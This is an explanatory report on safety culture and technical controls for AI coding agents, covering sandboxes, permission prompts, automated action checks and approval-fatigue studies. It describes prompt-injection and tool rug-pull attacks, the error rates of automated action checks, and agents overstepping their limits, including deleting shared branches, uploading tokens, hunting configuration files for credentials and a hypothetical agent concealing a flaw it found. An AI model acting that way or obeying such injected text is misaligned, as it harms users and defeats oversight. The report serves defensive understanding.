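# Safety culture around AI agent controls: onboarding, reporting suspicious tool behaviour and preventing bypass under pressure

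## AI agents, the controls on them, and who can change those controls

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step work by calling tools. A tool is any program or service the agent can call, from the command line on an engineer's laptop to a connector run by a third party. Engineers give agents jobs such as fixing a defect or upgrading a library, and their employers set agent controls, which are measures that limit, check or record what an agent does. Many of these controls run on the engineer's own machine, where the engineer can loosen them or switch them off. How well they protect an organisation therefore depends partly on what engineers do when a control gets in the way of their work.

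### Between a request and a finished task

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. For example, if an engineer asks an agent to repair a failing test, the agent might run the test, read the error message, open the relevant file, edit a few lines and run the test again. It may also install a missing library or search the web for an obscure error. One request can lead to dozens of actions that the engineer did not individually choose.

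The model only produces text. Software around it, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns that text into commands and feeds the results back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that written instructions shape what the model attempts, while permission rules in the harness determine what runs.

A colleague can review an agent's code change line by line, but the change may not show what else the agent did while producing it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of incidents in which agents deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) on a shared server, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Each of those sessions could still have produced flawless code. Coding agents run with the user's permissions,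 as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes, so by default an agent can delete or send whatever the engineer can.

### Why agents take dangerous actions

Anthropic attributes all three of those logged incidents to one of the four causes it lists, overeager behaviour, where the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. In another case from the log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. This behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like sensible problem-solving.

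An honest mistake happens when an agent acts on incorrect information. For example, it might wipe a database shared with other teams after mistaking it for a test copy.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads to steer it away from the user's task. For example, an attacker could write a bug report that includes a line telling the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address. When an engineer asks the agent to fix the bug, the model receives the report and the engineer's request as text in the same context, and it cannot reliably tell them apart.

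The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent that conceals a security weakness it has found instead of reporting it. Anthropic wrote in its post that it did not see misalignment in practice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to publish new advice on 20 August 2026. Misalignment may or may not explain those incidents, but one developer's earlier assurance is no longer enough to show that it doesn't occur in practice.

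When an agent tries to use a credential it should not have, the engineer often cannot tell whether it is overeager or hijacked, because the command looks the same. Anthropic's approach is to block the action whatever the cause.

### How a tool turns hostile

Injected instructions can appear in almost anything an agent reads. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a group that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists bug reports, review comments, documentation, error messages, release notes and web pages as possible sources. Tools deserve separate attention because engineers connect them deliberately and then tend to trust them.

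The model receives a tool's name, description and later its output as text, and whoever writes that text can put instructions in it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies say that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker can make a malicious tool more likely to be chosen by describing it persuasively. An attacker can also publish a tool under a trusted tool's name or break into an honest supplier's systems. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and gains the agent's access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

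A tool can also change after someone has approved it, which OWASP calls a rug pull. Suppose an engineer approves a calendar connector on Monday after carefully reading its description. On Thursday the supplier releases a new version with an added instruction for the agent to include the contents of a password file with every request. The engineer's approval was sound, and the tool changed without any action on their part. OWASP recommends saving a copy of each tool's definition at approval and comparing later versions against it.

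### The controls, one at a time

Coding agents that run on developers' own machines vary widely in their protections, according to IT Brief New Zealand's report on research by Alex Plaskett of the security firm NCC Group. Much of the detail below is about Claude Code, which Anthropic documents closely.

A permission prompt pauses the agent until a person approves or refuses an action. In Claude Code's manual mode, the prompt shows the command about to run and asks whether to proceed. A person who reads it can catch a dangerous action from any of the four causes, but users accept 93% of these prompts. A single engineer can turn the prompts off unless an administrator has blocked this. Anthropic advises running without prompts only inside an isolated environment where the agent can do no damage. *Balancing speed and safety*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, also warns against a setting that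 approves every call to a connected tool server.

Engineers can also reduce the number of approval prompts by choosing "don't ask again" for a command. This creates a standing allow rule, a saved setting that lets a type of action through without asking again. Claude Code stores the rule with the project and applies it in later sessions there. By default, each engineer can write these rules alone. The rules don't block anything, but they save engineers' attention for actions that need it. How much risk a rule adds depends on how broad it is. Letting a code formatter run freely adds little, while letting any script run freely allows the agent to do nearly anything. Anthropic says many users set up blanket rules of that kind for convenience. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, a university summary of NVIDIA's guidance, is stricter and advises against ever saving an approval for a sensitive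 action, because an attacker can use the same opening later.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, systems and networks an agent can reach. Network access is usually limited to a list of allowed addresses, so even a hijacked agent cannot send a password file directly to an address off the list. Permission rules are weaker here because they match the text of a command, and the same program can be run by a differently worded command. Anthropic tells users who need a firm boundary to use the sandbox. Sandboxes need upkeep because each new capability must be configured, and they restrict work that needs the network or the host machine. They can also have flaws that an agent could exploit, so the NCSC advises several layers of isolation. On an ordinary installation, the engineer can add an address to the list unless an administrator has removed that ability.

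Credentials with narrow permissions limit the damage when other controls fail. A credential is a key or token that proves who is making a request, and an agent cannot use a read-only database credential to delete the database. AWS recommends giving each tool server its own restricted credential instead of the engineer's. If another team issues that credential, the engineer cannot expand its permissions, but may still be able to give the agent a more powerful one. Sandboxes also often inherit the credentials in the developer's environment unless someone prevents it.

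Anthropic built an automated action check for people who would otherwise run agents without approval prompts. A second model reviews the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, and blocks what the user has not authorised. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions by its staff, the check blocked harmless actions 0.4% of the time. It let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The 17% figure is concerning, although the sample is small. Anthropic considers the check a substantial improvement on having no prompts, but arguably a step backwards from careful manual approval. An engineer can switch the check on or off and edit what it treats as trusted, within any limits the administrator has set.

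Peer review comes later, when a second engineer reads the change before it joins the main code. It can stop faulty or malicious code from reaching customers, but it cannot undo a deletion or a password leak. OWASP warns that agents often edit files outside the request, and that reviewers who focus on the request miss those edits. Protected branches enforce the review by blocking changes that a second person has not approved. An engineer without administrative rights over the repository, the shared store of code, cannot remove that requirement alone.

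Logs record what an agent read, ran and sent, so people can review its actions afterwards. They can also feed alerts while the agent is still working, but they don't block an action as it happens. An engineer can usually delete a log stored on their own machine. A log is much harder to lose if a copy goes straight to a separate system where neither the engineer nor the agent can edit it.

The remaining control governs many of the others. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a policy that an administrator deploys to every developer's machine. It overrides the developer's own choices, except for a few settings where the developer may be stricter. The policy can disable the mode that skips prompts, ignore personal allow rules, and limit the list of network addresses to administrators' entries. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes a similar arrangement managed through a web console.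 However, a policy file on a laptop does not govern a session in Anthropic's cloud, and a session left open for weeks can lag behind a new policy. Where the policy applies, engineers cannot change a locked setting on their own and have to ask an administrator.

The same control can be optional in one company and fixed in another, depending on who can change it. For example, two companies may limit network access to the same list of approved addresses. An engineer who needs an address that isn't on the list can add it if any engineer may edit the list, but has to ask an administrator if only administrators may.

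### What governments recommend

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The six agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend most of the controls above:

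- the minimum privileges a task needs, with credentials that expire when the job is complete
- a list of approved tools and versions, which the organisation checks regularly
- isolation, including no way for agents to write to their own logs
- human approval before high-impact actions, with people and not the agent deciding which actions those are

The NCSC's August advice is interim, and formal guidance will replace it. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the advice calls for sandboxes, network access denied by default where possible, credentials that expire as soon as is workable, tamper-resistant logs and the ability to stop an agent immediately. It also advises against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards.

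The May guidance is expert advice and does not measure how much harm each control prevents. It is far more detailed about machines than about the people who work with them. It recommends that organisations build AI literacy and assign responsibility for errors, but it includes little on how to stop engineers from loosening a control that hinders their work.

### Release night

In an invented case, a team has promised a customer a new version by midnight. At 11.20 an agent is finishing the last fix and tries to download a package, a bundle of ready-made code, from a server not on the sandbox's list of allowed addresses. The network limit blocks the download and the work stops. The colleague who looks after the list has gone home, but the company has not locked it, so an engineer on the team could add the server, or open the network entirely, in a few seconds.

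The fix probably does need the package. But agents sometimes invent plausible package names, and OWASP describes attackers who register those names and wait for someone to install them. An instruction planted on a web page could also have sent the agent to that server. The engineer would see the same error message in all three cases.

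## What safety culture means and whether it changes behaviour

In the invented release-night example, the company left the list of addresses unlocked, so what the engineer does at 11.20 depends on what people in that team normally do when a control stops urgent work. Safety culture usually refers to the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when nobody is checking. The idea comes from nuclear power, and most of the research on whether it prevents accidents comes from factories, hospitals, mines and oil platforms. None of the accident figures below come from AI agents.

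### From Chernobyl to a definition

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its review of the Chernobyl accident. People in the industry adopted it without agreeing on what it meant, so the IAEA's advisory group wrote a fuller account, *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4. The group defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that plant safety issues come first and "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

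That last phrase implies that attention should be proportionate. An engineer who studies every request to run a code formatter as closely as a request to use a production password is giving too much attention to the first or too little to the second.

The group divided safety culture into a framework and a response. Managers supply the framework, which includes clear responsibilities, training, enough staff that people don't have to rush, and rewards that don't favour output over safety. Staff at all levels respond by asking what could go wrong, following procedures and stopping to think when something unexpected happens. The group considered good procedures inadequate if people apply them mechanically.

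It also predicted that every organisation would reply, "But this is what we do already", and included an appendix of self-examination questions to get past that answer. The questions include whether staff follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available, and whether managers use a safety-related delay in restarting a plant to show staff that safety comes first.

Other definitions are looser. *What is safety culture*, from the UK rail industry's safety body, RSSB, says there is no universal definition and lists several, including "the way we do things around here". That phrase is easy to remember but too broad to be much use, because if culture is everything people do, it can't explain why they do it.

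James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, gave the idea a more practical form in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. He divided safety culture into four parts:

- In a reporting culture, people report their errors and near misses.
- In a just culture, they can do so without punishment for honest mistakes, though reckless acts still have consequences.
- In a flexible culture, decisions pass to whoever has the relevant expertise when work becomes urgent, whatever their rank.
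- In a learning culture, the organisation draws conclusions from what it hears and changes how it works.

The parts depend on each other. In a flexible culture, an engineer facing the blocked download at 11.25 on release night could call a security colleague with the authority to decide on it. If the package turned out to be fake, the engineer would report it, provided earlier reports hadn't got anyone into trouble. The company could then learn from the report, and might set up an approved source of packages so that the next team doesn't face the same choice.

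### Two teams with the same settings

Suppose a payments team and a search team use the same coding agent. Both run it in a sandbox with the same list of allowed addresses, leave permission prompts on, and pass an audit every three months. Then the company stops the audits. Six months later, the payments team has asked an administrator to change one setting that kept blocking harmless work, and its other settings are the same. The search team has opened network access on most of its machines and saved a rule that lets any script run.

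Compliance means meeting the rules, and the two teams complied equally well while the audits continued. Security awareness means knowing the threats and what the rules require. Both teams could have had that too, since an engineer can score full marks in a course on prompt injection and still open the network when a customer is waiting. The teams differed in safety culture, which concerns what they would do once nobody was checking.

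The request to the administrator is a better sign of safety culture than keeping the settings, because someone had noticed that a control was doing more harm than good and used the proper route to fix it. The payments team might have kept the settings only because nobody knew where to change them, which the IAEA's advisory group would call mechanical.

An organisation can survey its safety climate to find out which kind of team it has, without waiting for its audits to stop. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) describes climate as employees' shared perceptions of how much priority safety really gets, including which behaviour is rewarded and supported. Culture is the deeper layer of assumptions and values, which newcomers often learn informally as the proper way to think. A climate survey might ask engineers whether their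 manager would accept a late release to fix a security problem, but it would probably miss the senior engineer who shows a new colleague on their first day how to turn off the sandbox.

### Safety climate and accidents

Researchers have mostly studied climate, because they can measure it with a questionnaire. In the meta-analysis *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) found that work groups with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation was −0.39 across 13 studies and 421 groups, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Squaring it shows that climate is associated with about 15% of the variation in accidents between groups. This is a substantial link for something as hard to predict as an accident, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

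The link was much weaker for individuals. A person's own view of the climate had a correlation of −0.14 with accidents and injuries, across 27 studies and 27,639 people, possibly because climate is shared by a group and one person's opinion captures it poorly. But accidents to one person are also rarer and more random than accidents across a group, which would weaken the correlation anyway.

Safety behaviour had a stronger link with climate, at about 0.5 for both individuals and groups. The same people often rated both the climate and their own behaviour, so anyone who wanted to look good could have raised both scores and inflated the link. The link was at least as strong in the group studies that used records or outside observers, which is reassuring, but there were only three of them.

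Christian and colleagues also separated compliance, meaning safety behaviour the job generally requires, from participation, which is often voluntary. Climate appeared more closely related to participation (0.59 for both individuals and groups) than to compliance (0.48 for individuals and 0.40 for groups), though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. If the difference is real and carries over to work with AI agents, a good climate might encourage voluntary acts, such as reporting a connector that behaves oddly, more than it encourages people to keep a mandatory setting on.

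Knowledge alone looks less promising. It had the strongest link with safe behaviour, at 0.61, but no statistically significant link with accidents. Only three studies examined the link with accidents, which is too few to conclude that knowledge doesn't matter.

### Which comes first

Reverse causation could explain all of these correlations. Suppose an agent deletes a team's shared database in March, and in April a researcher surveys the team about whether managers take security seriously. The scores will probably be low. If the researcher then compares them with the past year's incidents, poor climate and incidents will be correlated, even if the climate was excellent in February.

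Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries after the safety climate survey from studies that counted them before it. At the level of groups and organisations, climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries (11 studies), and injuries correlated at −0.29 with later climate (10 studies). The difference is very small, and a 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke found the opposite order, with −0.33 for later injuries and −0.22 for earlier ones. Clarke mixed individuals and groups, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that influence runs in both directions, and that studies of past injuries can't show how much climate prevents.

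The link with later injuries also varied a lot between workplaces, and it weakened over longer follow-up periods. A survey from two years ago may therefore be of little use for judging a team today, especially if the team has since changed its manager or its tools.

Staff perceptions of management's commitment to safety were the only aspect of safety climate whose link with later injuries held up across different workplaces. The correlation was −0.30, meaning that stronger perceived commitment went with fewer injuries. Across four small studies, staff opinions of safety procedures had no clear link with later injuries. The finding about management fits the IAEA's emphasis on what managers do when safety and production conflict.

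Even when a safety climate survey is done before the injuries occur, it doesn't establish that climate caused them. A well-funded plant may have both newer machines and happier staff, and the machines could account for its lower injury rate. He et al. (2019), in *How is safety climate formed*, cite several meta-analyses and call climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes, which seems fair. But climate can predict outcomes well even if improving it wouldn't change them. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a more recent study, found a strong positive relationship between climate and safety performance and still called for research that could establish causality.

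The most useful evidence comes from organisations that tried to change something and measured the effect. Dyreborg and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of 120 attempts to reduce accidents at work. They found limited evidence that efforts to improve safety climate, such as training leaders to talk about safety, had modest effects over short follow-up periods. Improving the climate therefore probably reduces accidents somewhat, but there is no reliable estimate of how much.

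The implications for AI agents are even less certain. A factory worker who removes a machine guard risks their own hand, whereas an engineer who opens an agent's network access mostly puts customers and colleagues at risk and may never learn that a password leaked. Habits and management priorities might matter more here than in a factory, because engineers face less personal danger and get slower feedback. They might also be harder to establish, because the harm is easy to miss.

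### What the NCSC and the EU ask for

The UK's NCSC published general guidance on security culture in June 2025. In the NCSC's *Cyber security culture principles*, the term means the sense that people at work share of which security habits are normal and which ones the organisation values. The NCSC's *The cyber security culture iceberg* (2025) summarises the six principles, which in plain terms are:

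- Security should support the organisation's goals and help people do their work.
- People should feel able to report problems and suggest improvements without fear.
- The organisation should adapt its policies and practices as risks arise.
- Social norms should encourage secure behaviour.
- Leaders should behave securely themselves and promote trust and learning.
- People across the business should help write the rules, which should be easy to find and understand.

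The fourth principle bears most directly on engineers who loosen controls. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sets out how to build cyber safe cultures* describes unwritten rules about which shortcuts are fine and where the security team looks the other way. Its example is an employee who takes confidential files home on a USB stick. Telling people to stop won't achieve much if they do it because they are under pressure to work at weekends, so leaders have to deal with that pressure. The same reasoning would apply to a team that routinely opens network access before a release, whose manager would need to ask why the approved route is too slow.

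The NCSC describes a healthy culture but doesn't prescribe how to achieve it. In *Creating the right organisational culture for cyber security*, the post that launched the principles, Kate R admits that the NCSC is still learning how to change security culture systematically. This is consistent with the thin evidence on climate interventions.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, is aimed at model developers, who can use it voluntarily to show that they meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Enforcement of the underlying rules begins in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers who sign the code's safety chapter commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, includes this commitment in its model safety framework, alongside adequate resources and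 readiness for serious incidents. Under the code, signs of a healthy risk culture include leaders who explain the company's risk framework to staff, room to challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

However, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. It doesn't cover AI systems built on those models. A bank whose engineers use a coding agent has no duties under the measure, although it could use the signs as a starting point.

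### Why not just remove the switch?

If an engineer can turn off a control in a few seconds, the obvious fix is to remove their ability to do so. A company that spends its money on posters and workshops instead leaves the weakness in place. Worse, it can then blame staff for incidents because it has told them that security is their responsibility. A review can end with the engineer who opened the network, without anyone asking why the list of approved addresses was unlocked or why the only person who could approve an address had gone home.

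Evidence from other workplaces supports much of this. Dyreborg and colleagues found that engineering controls, such as machine guards, reduced injuries more than other approaches did, and worked best when they didn't depend on anyone deciding to use them. Safety training was ineffective without other measures. A sandbox is more like a machine guard when an administrator has locked it on than when each engineer can choose whether to enable it.

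*The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), from the UK government's Government Communications, gives a similar warning about AI tools, mainly generative AI assistants. Some organisations ask users to accept terms such as a promise to check every output. The toolkit says this is unlikely to work alone, partly because few people read the terms. It also casts doubt on human oversight where the person lacks the time, expertise or authority to challenge the tool.

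But someone has to run the controls that engineers can't switch off. An administrator decides which settings to lock and which addresses to allow, a manager budgets time for this work, and someone has to notice when the logging service fails and repair it. These people face deadlines too. An administrator tired of requests might allow every address, and the locked policy would then apply that decision to every laptop in the company. Locking settings moves choices from many engineers to a few administrators, so those administrators' habits matter more.

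Controls on agents need more continuing attention than most machine guards, because attackers look for ways around a sandbox and a connector can change after someone has approved it. Some actions are also difficult to enforce with technical controls. For example, no setting can make an engineer mention that a tool asked for a password it had no reason to need.

The objection is right that an organisation should first lock whatever it can without stopping legitimate tasks, and that it shouldn't use culture as a substitute. The two approaches are compatible, since Dyreborg and colleagues found moderate to strong effects when organisations combined several measures, particularly when these included engineering controls. The IAEA's definition also makes managers responsible for the framework, so an organisation that uses "culture" to mean only the attitudes of junior staff leaves out half of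 that definition. A culture programme answers the objection if its spending goes to safer default settings and a quick way to get an address approved at night, but not if it goes only to posters.

### Measuring culture without fooling yourself

An organisation can't observe culture directly, so it has to rely on signs. The signs below are worth tracking, but each can look good for the wrong reason.

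| Indicator | What a good result may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of machines with approved settings | Engineers keep controls on | Locked settings give the same result whatever engineers would choose, and the count may leave out unmanaged machines |
| Climate survey scores | Staff believe that managers give security priority | Staff may give the expected answer, and a company average can hide one careless team |
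| Reports of odd agent behaviour | People notice problems and speak up | A rise may mean more problems, and a fall may mean more silence |
| Recorded incidents | Controls prevent harm | Serious incidents are rare, and some go unnoticed or unreported |
| Number and age of open exceptions, meaning approved departures from a control | Managers close temporary gaps | A low number may mean that engineers have stopped asking |
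| Time from a report to a fix | Managers act on what they hear | Staff can close a report without fixing anything |

Incident counts are probably the most tempting measure and the least reliable. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, because of factors such as fear of discipline or of losing a valued incentive. A team with no recorded incidents might therefore be very safe, or its members might be afraid to report. Probst and colleagues, whose work *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* summarises, found more under-reporting where the safety climate was poorer, so a low count can be a symptom of the problem that the organisation wants to detect.

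Survey scores can also mislead because many questionnaires ask how dangerous the job is, which depends on the work as well as on the safety climate. Beus and colleagues found that such items made the link between past injuries and climate look stronger than it was. A survey of engineers should therefore separate "my agent can reach sensitive systems" from "my manager would support me if I stopped the agent".

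An organisation can resolve some of the ambiguity in report counts by comparing them with its logs. Suppose the logs show that a sandbox blocked 40 connections to unknown servers in one team last month, and the team reported two of them. Another team had five blocked connections and reported four. The second team sent only two more reports, but it reported 80% of its blocked connections, compared with 5% for the first. Most blocked connections will be harmless, so the organisation shouldn't expect a report for each one, but a gap that large is worth discussing with the teams.

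If engineers know the date of an audit, the organisation learns only what their settings look like on that date. Checking at random times and comparing the results with those from announced audits comes closer to measuring the difference between the payments team and the search team. This works only for settings that engineers are free to change, and it works better if the organisation uses the results to find out which controls get in the way. If a manager's bonus depends on the results, people have a reason to improve the figure rather than identify those controls.

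## Whether engineers read what they approve

Permission prompts protect an organisation only if someone reads them. Government agencies that recommend human approval for high-impact actions assume that someone will, as does any company that counts an engineer's click as a safeguard. The usual worry is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many similar prompts. Several research teams tested this in 2026. Their evidence, unlike the accident research on safety culture, comes from people supervising AI agents, though some of those people were not engineers.

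### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the largest test. Auto mode runs Claude Code with an automated action check in place of most permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

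The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

In this experiment, the testers added almost nothing to the check. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. Using both together would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who reviewed only the commands the check allowed might look harder at each one.

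Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, people who click quickly could be over-represented among those who had already answered 50 prompts.

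Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses, although it did add to them. A company that halves the number of prompts and changes nothing else would probably see a modest improvement.

There are good reasons to be careful with these figures. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers trust the check enough to leave the agent running. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, whereas an engineer might react to seeing the name of their own database in a deletion command. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless actions in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

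So 13.6% isn't a reliable estimate for engineers at work. But engineers would have to be several times better than these testers before reading prompts became a dependable control.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and 2.4% of those with the automated check did. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

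### 97% of prompts, 61% of plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same post, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because an engineer who reads every word will still approve 97 of 100 prompts if 97 are harmless. The tester experiment is more informative because Anthropic knew the right answer was no.

Users behave differently when the agent presents a plan of the steps it intends to take. They reject 39% of plans. The same people who click through prompts will evidently push back on an agent in some circumstances, and a plan lets them judge whether this is how they want the job done.

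The gap doesn't measure how much more carefully people read plans. An engineer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but few people have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder. The gap does suggest that people who seem inattentive may just have no opinion on what they're being asked.

### What developers say they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked how carefully the developers reviewed an agent's code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review.

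Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could be due to chance. A company therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully also check the agent's actions closely. The share who often skipped close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

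Wu and colleagues point out that skipping close review can be reasonable. An engineer who sees the same test command for the fortieth time has little to learn from it. Skipping review is much harder to justify for sensitive files. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited agent actions, so many of the others would have had no record to check later.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines, were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny. These included destructive commands and access to sensitive files. The developers may just be more careful people, or a diff may give them something definite to look at before they decide.

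Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The interviews help explain why. One practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Another said that with three hours left to deliver, they would test the result and ship it without reading anything. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is sensible as long as dangerous requests are easy to recognise.

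Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Suppose an engineer approves 30 package installations during a rushed afternoon, and the tool offers to stop asking. If the engineer accepts, the standing allow rule will still apply the next morning, even though they may have approved the installations only because they wanted to finish.

Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, which is a poor way to find out whether engineers read prompts. Nearly half of the Swedish team's respondents said they read requests carefully, but Anthropic's testers caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The groups and settings differ too much for that gap to show how much respondents exaggerated.

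### Why incident awareness went with less care

In the North Carolina State survey, 70% of the 147 developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review. Oddly, the figure was lower, at 43%, among the 46 who knew of none.

The survey asked everyone only once, so it can't show whether the carelessness or the awareness of incidents came first. Hearing about incidents might make people careless, perhaps because they come to see them as normal. But carelessness could also lead to awareness, since a developer who approves everything is more likely to have an agent leak a password and then know about that incident.

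Heavy use could also produce both, because people who use agents all day hear more stories about them and face more prompts. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and for how long developers had used agents, and the odds of skipping close review were still about 2.8 times as high in the aware group, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 5.8. But one developer who uses agents daily may answer 5 prompts a day and another 200, and the survey didn't measure the number of prompts or the pressure of the work. A general tendency to tick more boxes could also have contributed.

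The finding counts against the idea that engineers who know the risks will read the prompts. Trials in which some people receive training about the risks and others don't could show whether the training changes what engineers do.

### When people write their own rules

Another response to approval fatigue is to let people decide in advance what to permit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three approval schemes among 113 people. The study excluded anyone working in the software industry, so its results may not hold for engineers.

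Each participant supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action individually. For another group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining participants set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

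People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those with the automated review and about 40% for those who wrote their own rules.

The automated reviewer had referred all seven overreaching actions to a person, so every one that went ahead in that group had a participant's approval. Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under their rules, they had personally approved 133. They answered fewer prompts than the people who decided on everything (10.9 on average against 18) but approved a larger share of the overreaching actions they saw.

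Every action involving private data was overreach, so a firm rule of "never" would have stopped them all without blocking any required work. Only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it.

Some participants may have liked the idea of a lounge pass, and nobody was spending real money, so an approval is less clearly wrong here than in Anthropic's experiment. But participants reported a strong sense of control under all three schemes, including the one that blocked least. A survey in which engineers say they feel in control of their agents is therefore weak evidence that they are in control.

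### A command can hide what it does

An engineer can read a prompt closely and still not know whether to approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and identifies problems with user review in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the script contains.

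*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes the same command to clear out old build files and rebuild the software, and the approval prompt has the same text in both. Each project defines for itself what "clean" means, so the command deletes disposable files in one and the source code and its entire history in the other.

A system called Caper runs each command in an isolated container after saving a snapshot. It then sends a report of the effects to an automated approver and restores the snapshot if the approver rejects the command. On 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool concealed damage, harm occurred 7.8% of the time with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

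The approver in those tests was a language model, so the results don't show that people would make better decisions with the same report. The North Carolina State researchers list that as a hypothesis to test. It seems likely, since even an attentive person can't recover information that the prompt leaves out.

### How often automated checks are wrong

If people catch so little, handing approvals to software looks attractive, and it is already happening. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code has started interactive terminal sessions with the automated check on every plan since version 2.1.283.

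The check also has substantial error rates. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17% of real overeager actions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

The check's fast first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

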